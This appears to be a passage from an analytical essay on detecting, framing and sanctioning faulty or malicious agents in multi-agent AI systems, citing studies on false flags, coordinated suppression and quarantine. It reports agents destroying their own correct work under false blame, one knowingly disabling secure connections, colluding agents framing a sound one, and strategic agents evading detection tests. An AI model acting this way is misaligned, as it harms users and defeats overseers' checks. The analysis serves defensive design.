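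Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are deviant, and a detector catches 90% of deviants and wrongly flags 5% of sound agents. It flags 9 deviants and about 50 of the 990 sound agents, so about 15% of the agents it flags are deviant. Expelling every flagged agent would remove five or six sound agents for each deviant and leave one deviant in the group. Most flagged agents would be deviant only if the detector wrongly flagged less than about 0.9% of sound agents.

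Whether to expel a flagged agent depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the agent is deviant, H the harm it would do if it stayed and C the cost of losing a sound agent, expulsion is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C.

With the figures above, H must be at least 5.5 times C. That could easily be true for an agent with access to customer records but is unlikely for one that checks spelling.

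A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's errors, which is less likely if both detectors run on the same model. With independent errors and equal accuracy, retesting the 59 flagged agents would leave about eight deviants and two or three sound agents still flagged.

Real detectors can have high error rates even for common faults. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an AI auditor to look for ten kinds of failure in teams of medical agents, such as inventing facts or ignoring contradictions. Medical experts disagreed with 48 of the 200 flags they checked and 6 of the 200 clearances. About one flag in four was wrong, even though several of these failures were common. The share of wrong flags would probably be much higher for a fault found in only 1% of agents.

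A false accusation can do damage even if nobody expels the agent. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) took agents that had done correct work and blamed them for later problems the work had not caused. The agents had evidence that supported their work but could not check the facts that would have cleared them. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. In one task, an agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would disable secure connections to a website, then deleted it anyway.

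Of 14 models tested, the worst model damaged its own correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence in their favour. A control in the program that ran the agents reduced the harm by 74%, but it relied on signals from the benchmark that an ordinary team might not have. A team that suspects A should therefore block A from changing its earlier work during the investigation, rather than simply ask A to fix the problem.

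### How a coalition can frame a sound agent

Some false accusations are deliberate. Suppose A has 20 good ratings and no bad ones, which gives it a score of 21/22, or 0.95, under the Beta rule. If C and D each submit ten false complaints, A's score falls to 21/42, or 0.5. Giving less weight to complaints from distrusted agents would help only if C and D already had poor records.

Requiring proof of guilt helps protect against this attack because the proof must include A's own signature. But if C and D claim only that A's judgement is poor, no signed message can settle the matter, and the group must again weigh opinions.

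*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng et al., 2026) tested a similar attack in discussions among five agents, two of them malicious. In "targeted suppression", the two attackers kept casting doubt on one sound agent whether or not it was right. The group chose a wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases on average, depending on the model, compared with 32% to 47% when the attackers spread false information without coordinating. These figures don't show how often the group would have expelled the victim.

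Their defence treats an agent's critics as suspects when only a few others criticise it unusually heavily and its support falls sharply. But two sound reviewers who keep objecting to D's bad approvals would produce the same pattern, so Tao and colleagues give the suspects test questions designed to tempt malicious agents before cutting off their messages to the rest of the group. They report detection accuracy of up to 88%, though a strategic agent that recognised the test could still answer it honestly.

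### When the minority is right

Even when no agents collude, a group can also punish a sound agent by treating disagreement as a fault. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for locating failures while many processors train a language model, marks every worker whose result differs from that of a strict majority, and gives no verdict if there is no such majority. This is reasonable when healthy workers must all produce the same value and most workers are healthy. But if most workers share an error, the method marks the ones that are right.

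Language-model agents that disagree with the majority are right fairly often. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different companies debated 1,754 questions, and the final vote split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%), so a score that counted every dissent as an error would have been wrong in those cases.

Letting another language model decide when to overrule the majority gave worse results than leaving the vote alone. A simple classifier did better, using signs such as whether the dissenter kept its position and introduced new arguments, as well as GPT-4o's ratings of each side's reasoning. When it overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. The researchers tuned its threshold separately for each set of questions, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work.

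Discussion can suppress a correct minority view before anyone votes. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppressed agents' independent correction of errors. In the medical teams that Zhu and colleagues audited, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view in about 5% of 14,400 cases. None of these experiments let a group expel its dissenters, so they don't measure how often a group would expel a correct minority.

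Some reputation systems would make that outcome more likely. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent's score rises when it votes with the final decision and falls when it votes against it, so an agent could protect its reputation by guessing how the others will vote. MiniRep, which Zhang and colleagues designed for debates, carries some of the same risk because it also gives credit for agreement.

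Johnson reduces the problem by hiding votes until voting closes and by rewarding an agent that later challenges an accepted item successfully. In simulations with 100 agents, hiding the votes improved precision by more than eight percentage points, more than any other single component did. The reward helps only if somebody discovers that the dissenter was right. A safer rule would leave A's score unchanged when A dissents and adjust it only after a test or an engineer has settled the question.

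### Matching the response to the harm

A group that suspects an agent is faulty can sanction it without expelling it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several such sanctions, including offering the agent less valuable work or removing its access to tools, shared memory or communication channels. Standards for reporting an agent's status have begun to include such measures. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), for example, has separate labels for agents working with reduced permissions, in quarantine or under review.

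The options differ in how much harm they prevent and how easily the group can correct a mistake.

| Response | Harm it prevents | Cost if the agent is sound | Can the group undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower voting weight | Some influence on decisions, but none of the effects of contact | Slightly worse decisions | Yes, by restoring the weight |
| Review by an engineer | None until the review ends | The engineer's time | Nothing to undo |
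| Quarantine | Bad votes, and contact if others cannot read the agent's work | Lost work and fewer voters | Yes, by readmitting the agent |
| Expulsion | Future misconduct under that identity | Permanent loss of a good member | Only in part, if its memory and position are gone |

If D's mistakes are easy to reverse, such as approving a badly worded error message, the team can lower D's weight and keep collecting results. If its mistakes could leak customer records, quarantining D at the first reasonable suspicion makes more sense, and the team can readmit it if a review clears it. Expulsion needs stronger evidence in either case, because the team gains little by expelling D quickly once it is in quarantine.

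In the group of 1,000 agents, the team could quarantine all 59 suspects and have engineers review them. If each review took an hour, the work would take 59 hours, or about six and a half hours for each of the nine deviants found. The 50 sound agents would lose some working time but stay in the group. This assumes that the engineers can recognise a deviant, which is hard if D's mistakes look like ordinary ones.

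Quarantine can weaken masking, however. Suppose two of seven reviewers are deviant and the quorum is five. If the deviants get one sound reviewer quarantined, only four sound reviewers remain, and the deviants can block every change by staying silent. Lowering the quorum to four would restore progress, but two groups of four from the remaining six reviewers may share only the two deviants, who could vote for conflicting decisions and let both pass. The team needs a spare reviewer ready to take the suspect's place.

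A sanction that is easy to impose also makes false accusations more useful to an attacker. Johnson limits how many challenges an agent can file against accepted items and lowers the agent's score when a challenge fails. A review team could apply the same rules to accusations against agents, as long as the penalty is small enough that it does not deter honest reviewers who sometimes make mistakes.

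Johnson's sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspension and finally a ban. Agents that seem broken are first quarantined for a limited time, without escalation. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostility. This distinction seems unreliable, since an agent that has drifted makes systematic errors without hostile intent, and a strategic agent could add random errors to look broken. Johnson's simulations did not test any of the sanctions.

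Warnings may have little effect on agents that keep no memory between tasks, so Johnson has the system enforce restrictions and notify the operator in serious cases. Enforcement also has to cover what the suspect has already written. Other agents can still copy D's recent code from the shared record while D is in quarantine, so the team should hide that code until the review is over.
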